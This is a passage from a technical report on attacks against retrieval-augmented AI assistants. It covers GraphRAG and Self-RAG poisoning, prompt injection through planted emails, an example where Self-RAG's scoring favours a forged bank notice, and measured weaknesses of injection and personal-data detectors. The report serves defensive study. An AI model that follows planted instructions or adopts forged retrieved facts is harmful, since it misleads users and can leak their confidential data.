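| GragPoison | 79.5% | 53.8% | 10.7% |
| KEPo | 79.8% | 72.2% | 31.7% |

GragPoison still reached 80.2% on MuSiQue with local search, fairly close to the original result, but only 28.7% on the medical questions. CorruptRAG, which was designed for plain RAG, did about as well on average. The new results confirm that a graph weakens simple poisoning, but they give less support to the idea that targeting shared relations is the best way to overcome that effect.

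Global search resisted every attack better than local search. Chen and colleagues explain that global search ranks whole communities by relevance to the question, and a small amount of planted text rarely dominates a community. KEPo attaches its false claim to genuine facts, so the system can retrieve the right community and still give the wrong answer.

Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), also found fairly low attack success rates. He asked a LightRAG system 150 questions about UK building standards. DeepSeek V4 Flash built the graph, and the provider's updated version, V4.1, answered the questions. An attack counted as successful only if, in at least two of three attempts, the answer contained the attacker's value and omitted the correct one.

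Five passages in the style of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 33 questions (22%), and an attack modelled on GragPoison succeeded on 22 (15%). Before the tests began, the thesis had registered the prediction that the GragPoison-style attack would succeed more often. Both rates are much lower than those Liang and colleagues measured on LightRAG, and the newer model, the stricter scoring or the questions themselves could each explain the difference.

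LightRAG retrieved the planted text every time, even with one passage per question, but the model usually didn't adopt the false value. This should only partly reassure an operator, because in a smaller test with fabricated amendments to the regulations, the model repeated the fabricated notice in all 18 answers, often alongside the correct value. A reader who sees the right stair width and a false notice that it has changed may well follow the notice.

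KEPo's results also suggest that changing the answering model isn't enough to stop the attack. Chen and colleagues tried Gemini, Claude 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 on LightRAG, and the attack's success rate in local search varied by less than five points between them on each question set. All four are older than the strongest models available in late 2026.

### Checks that miss a false relation

Liang and colleagues tried several defences against GragPoison. Rewording the user's question lowered the attack's success rate by less than three percentage points, because the new wording still refers to the same entities. Allowing the model to use its own knowledge lowered it by less than six points. Generating three answers and comparing their reasoning prevented roughly 10% of attacks on the geographical and medical questions but didn't help on the cyber-security questions.

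Perplexity was almost useless for detecting GragPoison's planted text, which is ordinary prose. Qian's filter caught most PoisonedRAG passages because that attack had distorted their wording. A filter could hardly distinguish GragPoison text written by GPT-4o from genuine text, and to catch 80% of the planted text written by Llama 3.1 8B, it had to flag 60% of the genuine text as well.

Chen and colleagues got similar results when they tested three defences against KEPo. They reworded questions, told the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and scanned that text for suspicious patterns such as commands. None of these lowered the attack's success rate by even one percentage point. The last two defences target instructions, which the false history planted by KEPo doesn't need to contain.

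Labels showing how far to trust each source did better. When Liang and colleagues gave questionable sources a trust score of 3 out of 5 and clean ones 5 out of 5, GragPoison's success rate on MuSiQue fell from 89.2% to 45.7%. In practice, an operator doesn't know in advance which documents are false. A low score for all external email would cover the forged bank notice, but also every genuine notice from a supplier.

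### Changing the question or cutting a link

An attacker can also damage an answer without planting anything. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphRAG-LTM*, separate three levels of access:

- **Ranking feedback:** the attacker edits the question and sees which passages the system retrieves for it.
- **Retriever gradients:** the attacker can also calculate how each word affects the ranking, for example because the retriever is open source.
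- **Graph access:** the attacker can also delete relations from the part of the graph that the system assembles for the question.

The edits replace a few words in the question to push the most relevant passages down the ranking, while keeping the question's vector close to the original. With graph access, the attacker also deletes 5% of the relations, starting with those that connect the main subjects of different documents. At the company, deleting the link between the warehouse supervisor and the unloading bay would make it harder for the assistant to connect the late delivery to the HR meeting.

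Tang and colleagues measured the overlap between the words of each answer and those of a reference answer, as an F1 score. These are averages over three question sets and three retrievers:

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | 36.4 |
| Edited question, ranking feedback | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| Edited question, retriever gradients | 14.7 | 15.0 |
| Edited question and deleted relations | 13.9 | 14.1 |
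| PoisonedRAG, for comparison | 25.7 | 29.4 |

Ranking feedback alone cut the score by more than a third. Deleting relations added less than one point to the damage from gradients, though it did more harm to the retrieval of supporting evidence. In a separate test on 7,405 HotpotQA questions, deleting relations without editing the question lowered the score from 55.8 to 52.8. The choice of relations mattered, since deleting the same number at random had almost no effect.

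The losses from edited questions are hard to interpret as a security risk. A user who edits their own question spoils only their own answer. To harm someone else, an attacker would have to change the question before it reaches the retriever, perhaps by compromising software that rewrites queries. Some edits may also change what the question means, so the system might answer the new question correctly and still lose points because the reference answer is for the original question.

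On HotpotQA with Llama 3 8B, PoisonedRAG lowered the score by only three to four points in the main system, but by 13 and 16 points under two other methods of selecting evidence from a graph. How well a graph resists planted text therefore depends heavily on how the software chooses what to put in the prompt.

### Whether a hidden instruction survives extraction

A false fact can survive in a graph, but an instruction might not. Chen and colleagues argue that prompt injection fails against GraphRAG because an injected command contains no meaningful entities or relations for the model to extract, so it never enters the graph. They report that injection performed poorly in their tests.

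That argument works for the example given, a bare command to disregard earlier requirements and return nothing. It is much weaker for an email that reads like normal office correspondence. Requests between colleagues name people, files and tasks, which the extracting model is supposed to record. The EchoLeak email was written as a request to its human recipient, so it would have contained plenty of these details to extract.

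An instruction can also reach the answering model without entering the graph. Local search in Microsoft GraphRAG and LightRAG adds source text to the prompt, so a planted email can arrive there with its wording intact. Tang and colleagues' system uses the graph to choose passages, then gives those passages to the answering model. In their tests, indirect prompt injection lowered the average score from 30.8 to 26.8 with Llama 3 8B and from 36.4 to 30.5 with Qwen3 8B Base.

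The design suggests three possible outcomes for the graph records. The extracting model might drop a planted instruction. It might turn the instruction into a description, such as "the sender asks staff to forward the March invoices", which a later model may be less likely to obey. Or it might follow the instruction while building the index and write false records about other things in the same chunk. This last attack would be especially hard for a guardrail on user queries to stop, because it would happen before anyone asked a question.

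Community summaries rewrite the text again, but some false claims survive. With global search, KEPo obtained the attacker's answer for 27% of the questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. This result applies to false facts, and planted instructions may behave differently.

None of these studies tests whether a hidden instruction reaches entity descriptions or model-written summaries and whether the answering model then follows it. Tran and colleagues also describe research on GraphRAG attacks as limited. Operators therefore have no measurements to support relying on extraction to filter out instructions.

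### What deletion may leave behind

If the company discovers the forged bank notice and deletes the email, plain RAG software has to remove the email's chunks and their vectors. GraphRAG software also has to remove any records that came only from the email, and correct those that came from both the email and other documents.

The shared records are the hardest to repair. If 30 genuine documents and the forged notice all mention the supplier, the model may have combined 31 statements into one description. To remove the forged statement, the software has to rewrite the description from the other 30, then rewrite the summaries of the supplier's community and any larger communities that contain it. If it deletes only the forged notice's chunks, the false account number stays in the supplier's description.

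The closest measurement comes from a test in He's thesis, where the collection contained a genuine amendment to the regulations that was missing from the list of approved documents. A filter withheld the amendment's chunks from the prompt, but the amendment's wording still reached the prompt through entity and relation descriptions in 14 of the 16 cases where this was measurable. The descriptions didn't record which document they came from, so the filter couldn't exclude them. The answers were no less accurate.

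This test covered filtering, since the amendment was still in the index. Neither the thesis nor the other studies here delete a planted document and then inspect the descriptions and summaries. Still, the result shows that document-level controls can miss text that the model has already copied into the graph. If the company blocked the forged email at query time, the account number in it might still appear in answers.

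Liang and colleagues write that GraphRAG requires complete re-indexing when the collection changes, and they built a new graph for each collection size they tested. A full rebuild from the remaining documents should remove the forged notice's contribution, provided the software doesn't reuse old descriptions. But a language model has to process every chunk again, so operators have a reason to postpone the rebuild or update only part of the graph.

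An operator can test a deletion function by indexing and then deleting a harmless document that falsely links an invented company with a unique name to a real supplier. They should then search the stored descriptions, relations and summaries for the invented name, and read the supplier's description in case the model kept the claim but dropped the name.

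## How Self-RAG decides and checks, and where that fails

When the retriever returns the forged bank notice, the answering model can still reject it. Self-RAG trains the model to make roughly this kind of judgement. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) designed Self-RAG to fix two weaknesses of plain RAG: it retrieves passages even for questions that don't need them, and its answers often don't match the passages. Both problems occur without an attacker, but an attacker can write a passage specifically to pass the model's checks.

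### The four reflection tokens

A Self-RAG model writes its answer one sentence at a time and records its judgements along the way as reflection tokens, which are special tokens in its vocabulary. There are four types:

| Type | What the model judges | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Whether a search would help with the next sentence | Yes, no, continue |
| Relevant | Whether a passage contains useful information for the question | Relevant, irrelevant |
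| Supported | Whether the passage backs up the sentence | Fully, partially, no support |
| Useful | Whether the answer is a helpful response to the question | 5 (best) to 1 |

The model learns these judgements indirectly from GPT-4. Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 grade between 4,000 and 20,000 examples for each type of judgement. They then trained a smaller model, the critic, to reproduce the grades, and it agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time on most types. The critic added reflection tokens to 150,000 pairs of instructions and answers, with retrieved passages inserted where a search would help.

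Finally, they trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to predict the resulting text, including the tokens. They left the retrieved passages out of the training objective, so the models learned to write answers and grades but not to reproduce the passages. The critic is not used after training, so the answering model grades its own output.

GPT-4's labels covered the need for a search, relevance, support and usefulness, but not whether the author of a passage was honest. In a check of 50 samples, human annotators mostly agreed with the model's grades for relevance and support, but none of those passages had been written to mislead the model.

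### When the model searches

The software can simply follow the model's choice of retrieve token, or it can compare the probability of "yes" with a threshold δ. It then searches if

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no) + P(continue)) > δ

Asai and colleagues set δ to 0.2 for most tasks. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, "no" 0.6 and "continue" 0.1, the software searches even though "no" is the most likely choice. For a task that required citations, they set δ to 0, which makes the software search before practically every sentence.

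Skipping a search can prevent an attack, since a planted passage has no effect unless it enters the prompt. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the more complex RAG designs it tested remained vulnerable to poisoning, but that attacks were much less effective against designs that search only when necessary. One such design, FLARE, often answered without retrieving anything.

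The tests used public questions, many of which a language model can answer from its training. This protection probably wouldn't carry over to questions about the company's supplier payments, where the model has to search or guess. Raising δ would reduce exposure to the forged notice, but it would also make the assistant more likely to invent a number.

### How the grades choose an answer

Once the software decides to search, the retriever returns K passages (5 by default). The model drafts a next sentence from each passage and grades each draft. The software keeps the B best drafts (2 by default) and repeats the process for the following sentence.

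Each draft gets a score that combines the probability of its text with its grades:

f(y, d) = p(y | x, d, earlier sentences) + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

Here x is the question, d the passage and y the new sentence. The values s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the grades for relevance, support and usefulness, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are their weights. Each grade is the probability of the best token of that type, divided by the total probability of all tokens of that type:

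s = P(best token) / (sum of P over all tokens of the type)

If the model gives "fully supported" a probability of 0.56, "partially supported" 0.16 and "no support" 0.08, the support grade is 0.56 divided by the total of 0.80, or 0.7. The default weights are 1 for relevance, 1 for support and 0.5 for usefulness.

Suppose an employee in the purchasing department asks which account to use for a supplier. The retriever returns the genuine contract, which gives the account number in the middle of a long payment clause, and the forged notice, which announces a new number in one clear sentence. With invented grades and equal text probabilities, the scores might be:

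| Passage behind the draft | Relevance | Support | Usefulness | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine contract | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.30 = 1.90 |
| Forged notice | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.30 = 2.20 |

The software scores the draft with the forged number higher. The genuine draft would need a text probability 0.3 higher to tie. Real grades could favor the genuine draft, but the attacker has an advantage because they can write the notice to answer exactly this question, which the lawyer who drafted the contract was not trying to do.

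An operator who wants more reliable answers might give support more weight, which made citations more accurate in Asai and colleagues' tests. In the example, doubling that weight raises the genuine draft to 2.60 and the forged one to 3.15, widening the forged draft's lead from 0.30 to 0.55. A stricter setting that discards every draft graded "no support" would keep the forged number too.

### What "supported" leaves out

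A sentence gets the top support grade if the passage backs up every statement in it that is worth verifying. An answer that accurately copies the forged account number from the notice meets this standard. The model would have to compare the notice with other evidence, such as earlier invoices, to find out whether the number is correct, but the support grade is based on only one passage.

The grade also doesn't depend on permission, because the model receives the question, the passage and the answer so far, but no information about who may read the passage. If the buyer asks why the March delivery was late, the disciplinary letter is relevant, a sentence based on it can be fully supported, and the answer is useful. The grades would be the same if the HR adviser asked.

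Self-RAG improves agreement with sources. On questions that called for long answers, 66.9% of the 7-billion-parameter model's citations and 70.3% of the larger model's fully supported the statements they accompanied, compared with 2.9% and 2.3% for plain RAG on Llama 2 models without Self-RAG's training. This makes Self-RAG attractive to an operator who worries about invented answers, but the model will also follow a forged source more closely unless another check removes that source first.

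### Checks that depend on a prompt

An operator can also ask an ordinary model to check retrieved passages before it answers. This works with any model and needs no special training or reflection tokens, but it gives the operator no numerical grades to weight. The operator usually also asks the model to judge whether a passage is correct, which Self-RAG's support grade doesn't cover.

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *DisarmRAG*, tested common instructions of this kind against five existing attacks, including PoisonedRAG. They report that verification prompts cut average attack success from 82.3% to 22.3%. The baseline for this comparison was a prompt that asked for short answers, which made the attacks more successful. Averaging their full results over all five attacks and five models gives a clearer picture:

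| Instruction to the model | No request for brevity | With a request for short answers |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 56% | 74% |
| Check the passages for false information | 33% | 47% |
| Use real-world knowledge | 35% | 51% |
| Both checks | 23% | 31% |

The 82.3% figure matches the average of the three strongest attacks with a request for short answers. With both checks and no such request, those three attacks averaged 26.1%. For all five attacks, the fairest comparison is probably between no check and both checks without a request for short answers. Success fell from 56% to 23%, which is still a large effect for two sentences in a system prompt.

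Short answers may help the attacker because they leave the model no room to point out a conflict. Scoring could also explain part of the difference. In their main tests, Dai and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the false claim and omitted the correct one, and a longer answer is more likely to contain both.

The benefit also varied by model. With both checks and no request for brevity, the attacks still succeeded 39% of the time on GPT-4o mini, but only 16% to 21% on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-Max and QwQ. None of these models is among the strongest in use in late 2026.

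Other prompted methods have done worse against false facts. Zhang and colleagues tested InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, in which the model reasons about the retrieved passages before answering. On GPT-4o mini, they cut the success rate of planted instructions from 94% to 41% and 42%. PoisonedRAG instead plants false statements, which contain no command for the model to notice, and its success rate fell only from 62% to 57% and 58%.

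Dai and colleagues report that a compromised retriever restored attack success to above 90%, although their main results range from 65% to 95% and average about 82%.

An average can also hide new errors. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without poisoning, and with and without a defence. They found that existing defences prevented some attacks but also introduced the attacker's answer in unexpected places. A fall from 82 successful attacks per 100 questions to 22 could mean a defence prevented 60 and caused none, or prevented 70 and caused 10. The defences also ranked differently depending on the evaluation criteria, such as whether an answer had to endorse the false claim or only mention it.

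### Why private facts are harder to check

Prompted checks work partly because the model already knows something about the question. In *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave several models a single false passage and told them to use their own judgement if it seemed wrong. The instruction generally improved the answers of GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 70B, but it could make those of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B worse. With or without this instruction, all the models did better with no passage than with the false one.

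These studies used questions from public sets such as Natural Questions, which uses Wikipedia. Models haven't learned private facts such as a supplier's account number, so the reduction from 56% to 23% is probably too optimistic for a private collection, though none of these studies measures by how much.

The instruction could also introduce errors. If the company gives more sick leave than the law requires, a model told to trust its own knowledge might replace the company's genuine policy with the legal minimum. Su and colleagues found that sceptical prompting preserved performance on clean passages, but they tested facts the models could have learned in training.

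Other documents can supply what the model's memory lacks. In Su and colleagues' tests, passages that led directly to the right answer consistently offset the false ones, while passages that were only related to the question hardly helped. At the company, another invoice with the real account number would help more than 30 emails that discuss the supplier without giving that number.

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added more correct passages to the collection. PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 62% to 11% with a medium expansion and to 3% with a large one, partly because correct passages pushed the planted ones out of the top five.

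Self-RAG may make less use of such evidence than plain RAG. Plain RAG puts the notice and the invoices in one prompt, so the model can detect the conflict. Self-RAG drafts from each passage separately, so four invoices with the real number produce four competing drafts, and the answer still comes from the forged notice if its draft scores highest. This is an inference from the algorithm, which an operator could test by planting one false passage among several correct ones.

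### Poisoning tests on Self-RAG and corrective RAG

Corrective RAG, a design by Yan and colleagues, instead handles bad retrieval with a small separate model, the retrieval evaluator, which grades the retrieved passages before the answering model uses them. Because the evaluator is outside the answering model's weights, it counts as a guardrail on the retrieved context.

Zou and colleagues tested both designs directly in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). They planted five false passages for each question, and the systems retrieved five. In each cell below, the first figure is for an attacker with no access to the retriever, and the second is for one who can read its parameters:

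| Question set | Plain RAG | Self-RAG | Corrective RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 97% / 97% | 77% / 74% | 78% / 82% |
| HotpotQA | 99% / 94% | 87% / 79% | 76% / 70% |
| MS MARCO | 91% / 90% | 73% / 75% | 74% / 72% |

Attack success averaged about 95% on plain RAG, 78% on Self-RAG and 75% on corrective RAG across the six tests. The retriever returned the planted passages equally often in all three designs, so any protection came from later steps. Zou and colleagues attribute the remaining successes to the relevance of the planted passages, since the checks are supposed to favor relevant text.

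The improvement may not come from the checks. Self-RAG needs its own trained model, so switching to it changes the model as well as the method. Zhang and colleagues reran PoisonedRAG on plain RAG with GPT-4o mini and got an attack success rate of 62% on Natural Questions, where Zou and colleagues had reported 97%. They think the different language model is the likely reason. If so, changing the model alone can lower the success rate by more than the difference between plain RAG and Self-RAG.

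The tests are also harsh because five passages were planted and five retrieved, so the model often had no genuine passage to choose. Grading might work better against a single forged notice among four genuine documents, at least when the genuine documents answer the question clearly.

Dai and colleagues tested Self-RAG with a compromised retriever and measured attack success rates of 82% to 88%. The retrieved context contained an instruction as well as false statements, so the results are also evidence about injection. They don't show how Self-RAG handles an ordinary planted email, because the attacker controlled what the retriever returned.

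### Injection and extraction under Self-RAG

The remaining arguments about Self-RAG's resistance to injection and extraction are inferred from its algorithm, and some favour the design. In plain RAG, the planted email about sick leave could be used to steal data because it shared a prompt with the employee's file. In Self-RAG, the model drafts each sentence from the question, one passage and the answer so far. When it reads an instruction in the planted email, it therefore doesn't see the other four passages from the same search.

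When Self-RAG drafts a sentence, it has access to the earlier sentences of the answer. If the first sentence gives the dates of the employee's absence, an instruction in a passage retrieved for the second sentence could tell the model to put those dates in a link. The resulting draft would still have to score higher than the drafts from the other passages. But the same model reads the instruction and grades the drafts, so the instruction might influence the score of its own draft, whereas a separate guard model would grade the text with different weights.

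An operator who imitates Self-RAG with prompts may lose this separation. If the software puts all five passages into one prompt and asks an ordinary model to grade them, the model reads the planted instruction and the employee's file together.

Drafting from one passage at a time limits how much an extraction attack can get from each answer. If retrieval is random across 5,000 chunks, as in the earlier calculation, and each answer is one sentence based on one chunk, 250 queries would reach about 5% of the collection, compared with 39% for a plain RAG system that reveals all ten retrieved chunks. The attacker would also get only a sentence from each chunk. Longer answers would reveal more, because the model can search again for every sentence.

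The relevance grade might also hinder attacks that pair random text with a command to copy, since few passages would be relevant to such a query. It would do little against ordinary questions like those used in IKEA, because that attacker wants a well-supported answer.

Citations could make membership inference easier. Self-RAG can cite a passage for each sentence and add its own assessment of whether the passage supports that sentence. If the interface shows both, a colleague who asks about the warehouse supervisor's warning learns that a document on the subject exists and that the answer matches it. With plain RAG, they would have to infer this from the answer's wording.

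### Using repeated searches to raise costs

Self-RAG's repeated drafting gives an attacker a way to waste the operator's computing budget. Suppose an answer has ten sentences and the model searches before each one. With the default settings, the work is as follows:

1. For the first sentence, the system searches once and the model writes five drafts.
2. The software keeps two drafts. For the second sentence, it searches once for each, and the model writes ten new drafts.
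3. The same happens for the remaining eight sentences.

The total is 19 searches and 95 drafted sentences, compared with one search and ten sentences for plain RAG. The model can process the drafts in parallel, so the user may not notice much delay, but the operator still pays for the computing.

Any authorised user could trigger this by asking for long answers with many facts. A company that charges customers a fixed monthly fee would be more exposed than one that charges by use. An outsider might do something similar by planting a document that leads the model to cover a long list of topics.

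Some systems could also repeat the search for the same sentence. If they rewrite the question and search again whenever an evaluator rejects the passages, a question the collection can't answer will use every permitted attempt. With five attempts and five passages each, the evaluator checks 25 passages and the user still gets no answer. Without a limit, the loop might not end.

These totals are calculated from the algorithms, not measured in real attacks. They show that an operator needs to limit the number of searches and the amount of drafting per question. A limit on questions per hour doesn't control most of this work, because one question can require nearly ten times as much drafting as another.

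### What a web search sends outside

Corrective RAG can send confidential information out of the company without any attacker. When its evaluator grades the internal passages as poor, it falls back on a web search, which sends a query to an outside search provider.

Suppose the HR adviser asks whether a named employee can return to night shifts after treatment for epilepsy. The company's files contain a general sick-leave policy but nothing about epilepsy, so the evaluator gives the passages a low grade. If the software sends the question to the search provider, the provider receives the employee's name and diagnosis. Shortening the question to keywords may not help, because the name and the diagnosis are the words most likely to remain.

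Permission filtering doesn't prevent this because the adviser is allowed to ask. An output guardrail acts too late because the query leaves before the model writes the answer. How much leaks depends on how the operator's software builds the query, so this is a design risk rather than a measured leak rate.

The fallback is most likely to run when the collection has no good answer, as is the case for some of the most sensitive questions. A finance director may ask about a takeover target months before anyone files a document about it. The search provider could then learn of the interest in that target before most of the company's employees do.

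Using web results also lets an outsider attack the system without getting a document into the company's index, because a page that ranks well in a web search can reach the prompt whenever the fallback runs. An employee who sees web citations in an answer can infer that the evaluator found no good passage among the files they are allowed to open.

Self-RAG can have the same problem if an operator connects it to the web. Asai and colleagues added five web results per question in some of their tests, which was harmless because the questions were public. But after the first sentence of an answer, Self-RAG searches with the previous sentence as well as the question. If the model has just written a sentence from a personnel file, the next web query could contain details that the user never typed.

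Asking users to approve each outgoing query would help with corrective RAG, since the HR adviser could delete the employee's name. It would be much less practical with Self-RAG, where a ten-sentence answer could involve 19 queries, 18 of them containing text from the draft answers.

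## What guardrails detect and what they miss

Self-RAG's grades don't depend on who is asking, and neither do the results of most guardrails. Developers design each guardrail to detect one kind of problem in a text, but an answer can reveal a secret without containing any of those problems.

### Five checks and one polite question

Suppose permission filtering at the company is out of date. The HR adviser, who has no right to open supplier contracts, asks what discount the main haulage firm gives the company and when the agreement ends. The assistant replies that the discount is 12% and that the agreement ends in March 2028. Both facts come from a confidential contract, but five common checks would probably all pass the exchange:

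| Check | What it looks for | Why it passes this exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Material such as threats or help with violence | A discount isn't dangerous |
| Injected instructions | Text that tries to redirect the model | Neither the question nor the contract contains any |
| Forbidden topics | Subjects the operator has listed | Buyers need to ask about contracts, so the operator hasn't listed them |
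| Personal data | Names, phone numbers, card numbers and the like | The answer identifies no person |
| Unsupported answers | Statements that the retrieved context doesn't back up | The contract backs up both facts |

The check for unsupported answers even helps an attacker, because it removes invented details and leaves the accurate ones.

According to *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), Guardrails AI gives operators a framework of validators, while Llama Guard was trained to screen inputs and outputs using general safety taxonomies. Such taxonomies can't include one company's rules about who may read which contract.

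A list of forbidden topics comes closest to stopping the leak. The operator could forbid contract terms, but the buyer would then lose access to them too. A topic rule that applied to the HR adviser but not to the buyer would be a crude permission check, because it would rely on wording, an unreliable guide to which documents an answer draws on.

*SafeGPT* (2026) includes a check for company secrets that compares text with material from internal documents. This makes sense for stopping staff from pasting secrets into an outside chatbot. But in a RAG assistant, every good answer resembles an internal document, so resemblance can't separate a leak from a normal reply. A vendor also can't supply a ready-made definition of a secret because, as *SD-RAG* (2026) points out, what counts as sensitive can differ between data owners and change over time.

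*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six language models could read 105 synthetic clinic documents and work out who should see each one. The models assigned the right sensitivity level to 78% to 86% of the documents. They were far worse at naming the roles that may read a document, and in the worst case matched the researchers' list for only 23%.

Some of that gap may reflect the researchers' choices in writing the lists, since two clinics could reasonably differ on whether a nurse may see a billing record. But when Thornton and colleagues had the models label the same documents five times with an identical request, between 13 and 124 of 2,520 access decisions changed, depending on the model and its settings. In a separate test on 214 disclosures from court cases about HIPAA, the US health privacy law, the most accurate set-up was right 87.8% of the time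 but allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits.

### Injection detectors and unfamiliar text

A planted instruction at least leaves text that a detector can find, so operators can run a small classifier over each retrieved passage and drop whatever it flags. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Zhuowen Liu, 2026) compared fifteen such detectors on three public benchmarks. BIPIA is the closest of the three to a document collection because it hides instructions in emails, tables and answers about code. AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate assistants that use tools, so their text consists of things like calendar entries, bank records and product listings.

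For each benchmark, Liu set every detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless texts, then measured the share of injections it caught. The last column shows false alarms on harmless AgentDojo texts at the detector's default threshold:

| Detector | Caught, BIPIA | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | False alarms by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (2025) | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% |
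| Sheltron (2026) | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2, larger version (2025) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 30.1% |

An operator who chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which missed nearly every attack in AgentDojo. The difference is largely due to PIGuard's training data, which included 1,116 BIPIA texts. Liu tested it only on attacks that were not in that data, but the emails and tables around those attacks resembled the ones it was trained on.

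Training on the wording of an attack did not ensure that a guardrail would catch it in unfamiliar text. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short standalone prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the texts containing those instructions and 55.8% of the texts containing the nine that were not in its training data.

Although Liu didn't test any RAG system, this implies that a detector may work on a company's emails but do badly on the tables of entities and relations that GraphRAG software builds from them, because tables are a different kind of text. Operators would need to test detectors on both.

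False alarms also depend on format. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless texts, and PIGuard gave the highest possible score to a message that only confirmed a password change. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo records but kept the values, PIGuard's false alarms fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many injections as before. This change is easy to make, but PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of injections at the stricter 1% setting.

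*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a set of combined defences wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved contexts, mostly because they contained text that looked like instructions, as technical manuals do. The company's email archive would probably cause similar false positives because it contains many requests between colleagues.

Some kinds of injection are harder to detect than others. In BIPIA, PIGuard caught 93% of the instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task, the next best detector caught 39%, and every other approach in the comparison caught at most 20%. These instructions matter less than ones that send data out, but they can still ruin an answer.

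Using a general-purpose model as the detector doesn't solve the problem. Liu asked Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B whether each text tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. They caught 54% to 78% of injections in the two tool benchmarks, fewer than the best dedicated detector. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested much newer models on web pages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had the lowest false-alarm rate of the frontier models, at 3.8% to 4.8%, and an F1 of 84.4 to 86.5. BrowseSafe-Guard, a dedicated detector with only 0.8 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 93.0 to 98.3. It shares the benchmark's name, so it may have been trained on similar pages and could do worse on a company's files.

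*BrowseSafe++* also found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injected instruction, the same model flagged the page as an attack when asked only to classify it. An operator may therefore benefit from running detection as a separate step, even with the same model. But a good detection score is no evidence that the model will ignore injected instructions while answering a question.

All of Liu's detection rates are for fixed attacks from public benchmarks, and an attacker who adapts to a particular detector would lower them.

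### The cost of a 1% false-alarm rate

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but attacks are rare. Suppose users send 10,000 queries, of which 10 are attacks, and a filter detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless queries. It catches 9.5 attacks on average and raises 99.9 false alarms, so the share of alerts that are real is

9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9) ≈ 9%

If a security analyst spends five minutes on each alert, the 109 alerts take about nine hours, most of it spent reading harmless questions. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 49% of alerts would be real, and reviewing them all would take less than two hours. Raising detection from 95% to 100% instead would leave the share of real alerts at about 9%.

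Screening retrieved passages causes more false alarms per query, because each query retrieves several passages. With five passages per query and a 1% false-alarm rate, about 5% of harmless queries would have at least one passage flagged, if the errors were independent. Liu measured a similar effect in AgentDojo. At its default setting, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless texts but would have interrupted 59.8% of the tasks, because one flagged text is enough to interrupt a task.

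The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next. If it silently drops a flagged contract clause, the buyer may get a confident answer based on the remaining four passages and never learn that one is missing.

### How much personal data detectors find

Detectors do best on personal data with a fixed format. In one test from *GLiNER Guard* (2026), simple rules scored a perfect F1 on email addresses and 95.5 on bank card numbers. Names and diagnoses have no such format, so a detector has to infer them from the surrounding words.

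*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal et al., 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. The most sensitive category covers dates of birth and matters such as health, religion and criminal offences. Microsoft Presidio, which combines patterns with a conventional language-processing model, found 7% of these items. GLiNER found 42%, OpenAI's Privacy Filter 57%, GPT-4.1 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 77%. Presidio found 2% of partial mentions, such as initials or the last four digits of a number, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%.

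Even a detector that finds 77% of sensitive items will often miss some in a real document. If a disciplinary letter contains five sensitive items and the detector finds each independently with that probability, it finds all five only 27% of the time.

The mix of languages may have hurt Presidio, but it also did poorly in *PIIBench* (2026), which draws on English sources. It found 12.7% of personal data there and no names of organisations. The test counted an item only if the detector marked its exact start and end, so a detector that caught only the surname in a full name got no credit for that name. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reports that its own model found 72% of personal data in legal text and 68% in medical text, while other GLiNER models found 31% to 43%.

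Reported recall also depends on who wrote the labels. Hsu and Berlin (2026), who work at Cisco, compared Cisco's detector with three others in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*. They set each one to raise false alarms on at most 0.1% of real chatbot conversations. On one multilingual dataset, all four found at least 98% of email addresses. For credit card numbers, Cisco's detector found 98%, NVIDIA's 69% and Fastino's 57%.

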